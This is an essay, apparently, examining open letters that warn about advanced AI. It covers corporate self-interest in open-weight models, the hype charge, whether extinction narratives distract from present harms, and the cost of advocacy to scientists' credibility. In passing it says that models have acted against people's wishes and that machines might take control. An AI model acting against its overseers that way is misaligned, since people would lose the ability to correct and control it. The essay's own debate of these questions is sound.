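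Their interests also differ. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It admits that nobody can recall a model after release, but argues that outsiders would find more faults in open models and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'.

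The signatories wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The signatories include Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Several of these companies sell the chips or cloud computing needed to run open models, so they would gain from their own proposals.

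Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign. According to Willison, it published its own position three days later, in which Amodei called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Each company's view of the danger fits its business fairly well. OpenAI backed both letters, which may prove awkward, because if open models become good enough to automate AI research, governments could hardly control the pace of that research without restricting them.

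Companies don't need open letters to reach policymakers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a group supporting President Trump, according to Fortune (2026). In July he made it clear to journalists that he didn't support a ban on open models, though he avoided saying so directly.

Individuals can have mixed motives too. CBS News reports that when Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, he was quietly founding a company to compete with the companies he wanted to stop. The National Review suspected the letter's organisers of wanting money, because its high-minded warnings led up to a request for public research funding. The magazine added that new regulators are especially easy to capture. Safety researchers would benefit from such funding, just as cancer researchers benefit from cancer funding, and officials should discount their requests accordingly. Microsoft's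 letter involves the same conflict of interest.

The history of other industries counts against the hype theory. Yampolskiy points out that tobacco companies denied for years that cigarettes were harmful, and that oil companies rejected concerns about the climate. He expects AI companies to have the same motive to play down the danger. AI differs from tobacco in that its dangerous abilities are often the valuable ones. A model that can find unknown security flaws is frightening, but a bank will pay a lot for it, so a warning about it can be both true and good advertising.

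A company's warning that AI is dangerous is weak evidence if the company would probably have issued it anyway. To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and that a company would issue a warning with a probability of 90% if it is and 80% if it isn't. The company's warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%. If an independent scientist would warn with a probability of 50% if the danger is real and 10% if it isn't, the scientist's warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 36%. The company's warning is still no reason to lower the estimate, as people do when they conclude that a danger must be fake because someone profits from it.

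The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. This gets the history wrong, because Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, and I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was almost no AI industry. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball also argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

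Some claims about AI have certainly been exaggerated. CBS News reported that mathematicians ridiculed an OpenAI researcher for claiming that ChatGPT had solved open problems, when it had only found the solutions online. Max Tegmark told CBS that plenty of AI is overhyped, but that progress over the previous four years had been faster than most people predicted. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

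The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that people with no stake in the companies are worried too. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society excluded anyone with significant ties to the industry. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, despises the companies. Its director, Evan Greer, said in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can't trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say" but should believe that the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation of both present and future harm.

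Many of the letters were signed by both academics and people from industry. Signatories of CAIS's extinction statement include professors from KAIST in South Korea and the University of Michigan as well as company executives. More than half of the signatories of the economists' letter of July 2026 were economists, but the investor Vinod Khosla and dozens of other technology figures also signed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Organisers could ask signatories to declare their interests. The Science Media Centre asked this of the ten experts who commented on the extinction statement, and eight did so.

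### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harm

The pause letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, were unhappy with the citation and published a reply within days. They wrote that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" while people and companies were doing real harm with existing systems. They mentioned the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the growing power of a few companies.

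They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated material, but thought fearmongering overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them responsible for what their products do. In their view, a pause was the wrong remedy for harm caused by how companies choose to build and sell AI.

An editorial in *Nature* added that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Events in Washington give the first argument some support. A congressional commission recommended racing to build AGI, and President Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep the country in the lead.

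*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that the two camps make about each other. Researchers concerned with present harm say that the other side takes money and attention from them, recruits students for companies that are causing the harm, and places its people in influential positions. Researchers concerned with extinction reply that ignoring a possible catastrophe to work on bias is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, and they dispute that they have more resources. Bristow and colleagues think the division is partly an illusion. Both camps believe companies don't take responsibility seriously enough, and they support many of the same policies. The usual labels are also misleading, since "short-term" problems such as discrimination will last for decades, and a "long-term" problem such as loss of control could cause serious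 harm within ten years.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about various risks.

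Participants who had read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people worried more about these immediate problems than about extinction. Each experiment had roughly a thousand people per group, so the researchers would usually have detected even a small drop in concern about the immediate problems, of about an eighth of a standard deviation.

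This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about present harm. But reading a few headlines once isn't the same as living through years of coverage, and the experiments measured worry. People can worry about several things at once, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Nobody has shown experimentally whether the letters push other subjects out of newspapers or parliamentary debate.

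There are signs that the letters can draw government money away from AI's present harms. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. The programmes that fund research on hacking, weapons and loss of control spend little on child safety or mental health. But governments might not have spent this money on present harms even without the letters, and the renaming was part of a turn towards national security. The pause letter also covers propaganda and jobs in its opening paragraphs.

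### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

The remaining complaint is about how campaigning by scientists affects science. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. set out the usual terms for this discussion in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He compares advising a government to helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. An issue advocate recommends one restaurant, while an honest broker describes all the restaurants in town and leaves the choice to the visitor. In general, an advocate tries to narrow the choices and a broker tries to widen or clarify them.

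Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, when scientists claim to report only the science but use it to push a particular policy. He also warns that if every expert becomes an advocate, nobody is left to act as an honest broker, who explains the options. Honest brokers are usually committees, because a group whose members hold different views is less likely to leave out options they dislike.

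FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence is open issue advocacy. The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence without recommending policies, is closer to honest brokering. *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to classify because it aims to give governments an option they lack, but that option suits people who favour slowing down. Bengio chairs the report and also signed the call for a ban. He is entitled to do both, but his signature gives ministers who oppose a ban an excuse to distrust the report.

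How much trust scientists lose through advocacy depends on what they advocate. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. In the mildest, he reported a recent finding. In three others, he described the risks, discussed the pros and cons of possible solutions, or called for action in general terms. In the last two, he supported a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from coal power plants or building more nuclear plants.

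His credibility was about equally high in five versions and fell only when he supported nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists as a group was the same after all six. With about 206 people per version, the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. A second study from the same year, by Lindsey Beall and colleagues, tested how credible 2,453 Americans found a scientist on subjects including flu and marijuana. Recommending a solution made the scientist more credible in some cases and less credible in one.

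Supporting a politician is much riskier. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Floyd Zhang showed the endorsement to some of the 4,260 Americans in an experiment, which he published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. Trump supporters who saw it trusted the journal far less and scientists in general somewhat less. They were also over a third less likely to ask for *Nature*'s articles about COVID-19 when Zhang offered them. Biden supporters' trust barely rose, and the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

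Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg found a similar penalty in *Politicized Scientists* (2024). They showed about 3,700 Americans invented profiles of academics with different political leanings. People found the neutral academics most credible. The further left or right an academic's posts leaned, the less people believed the academic and wanted to read their work. The penalty was largest among people with opposing politics.

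Many people nonetheless want scientists to take part in politics. In 2025, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published a survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries. It found that 52% wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought scientists shouldn't actively advocate specific policies.

None of these experiments used a letter about AI, so applying them here takes some guesswork. A request for more safety research resembles the general call for action in Kotcher's experiment, and probably doesn't hurt its signatories' credibility. A ban is more like the recommendation to build nuclear plants, because both are specific measures that many people dislike. FLI reduced the risk of seeming partisan by recruiting both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. This protection would disappear if one American party adopted the ban and the other opposed it, and the main bill in Congress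 already comes from Bernie Sanders.

### Facts and values in *Pacing the Frontier*

Readers can tell how much of a letter is science by examining each sentence. *Pacing the Frontier* is short enough to examine in full.

| Sentence, in brief | Type | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could make the future dramatically better, but this isn't guaranteed | Forecast, with a judgement about what is better | Measure benefits such as longer lives, then argue about the rest |
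| The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research | Fact about beliefs | Compare their public statements with their internal plans |
| The speed-up is hard to predict, but there is a real risk that people won't keep up | Forecast | Track the pace of research and how many known faults human and AI reviewers miss |
| Society may need the option to buy time | Forecast and value judgement | Find out how long security measures take; no data can show what a delay is worth |
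| Companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone | Fact | See what happened to those that did |
| The world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier | Fact | Try to cheat the existing methods of verification |
| The US government should support an international effort to develop these tools | Value judgement | No experiment can settle it |

Most of the letter makes factual claims, and these are fairly safe. AI employees are well placed to make them, though someone outside the companies should check the forecast. The signatories' expertise in AI gives them much less authority on the sentence about buying time, and hardly any on the last sentence.

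By contrast, the central sentence of FLI's 2025 statement, which CyberScoop quotes, only demands a ban and gives the conditions for lifting it. The factual claims are all in the preamble. Scott Alexander defends the statement by arguing that people can agree on a goal before they have a plan. That makes sense for a shared value, but it wouldn't excuse missing evidence.

Two people can agree on every fact and still want different policies. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or about eight million lives by Gowers's arithmetic. Suppose it would also delay medicines that could have saved six million people, a tenth of the roughly 60 million who die each year. Someone who counts future generations would choose the delay, since extinction would prevent them from being born, but a person who feels a stronger duty to patients who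 are already ill might choose the medicines. More research could correct these numbers, but it couldn't settle which of them was right.

### Which complaints survive

The complaint that nobody has explained the danger was a fair criticism of the extinction statement in 2023, but it is much weaker today. Researchers have described how an AI system could come to act against people's wishes, and models have behaved in some of the predicted ways outside the laboratory. The precise probabilities of extinction that signatories like to quote still have almost no basis.

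Companies' self-interest is a good reason not to count their endorsements as evidence of danger, and to watch closely when officials turn a letter into rules. But it doesn't explain letters from people who have nothing to gain. Warnings about extinction probably don't make the public forget about present harm. They could still draw governments' attention and budgets away from it, and someone could test this by comparing how legislators spend their time before and after a major letter.

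Scientists can ask for research without losing much trust, but they should be more careful about calling for bans and should stay away from parties and candidates. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that when companies warn about their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth. That is a political demand, and a reasonable one to make of the signatories' employers.

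The letters are political, as every request to a government is. This would be a serious fault only if the signatories presented their preferences as findings, and most don't. The extinction statement comes closest to doing this, because readers can easily mistake "should be a global priority" for a scientific result when hundreds of scientists have signed it.
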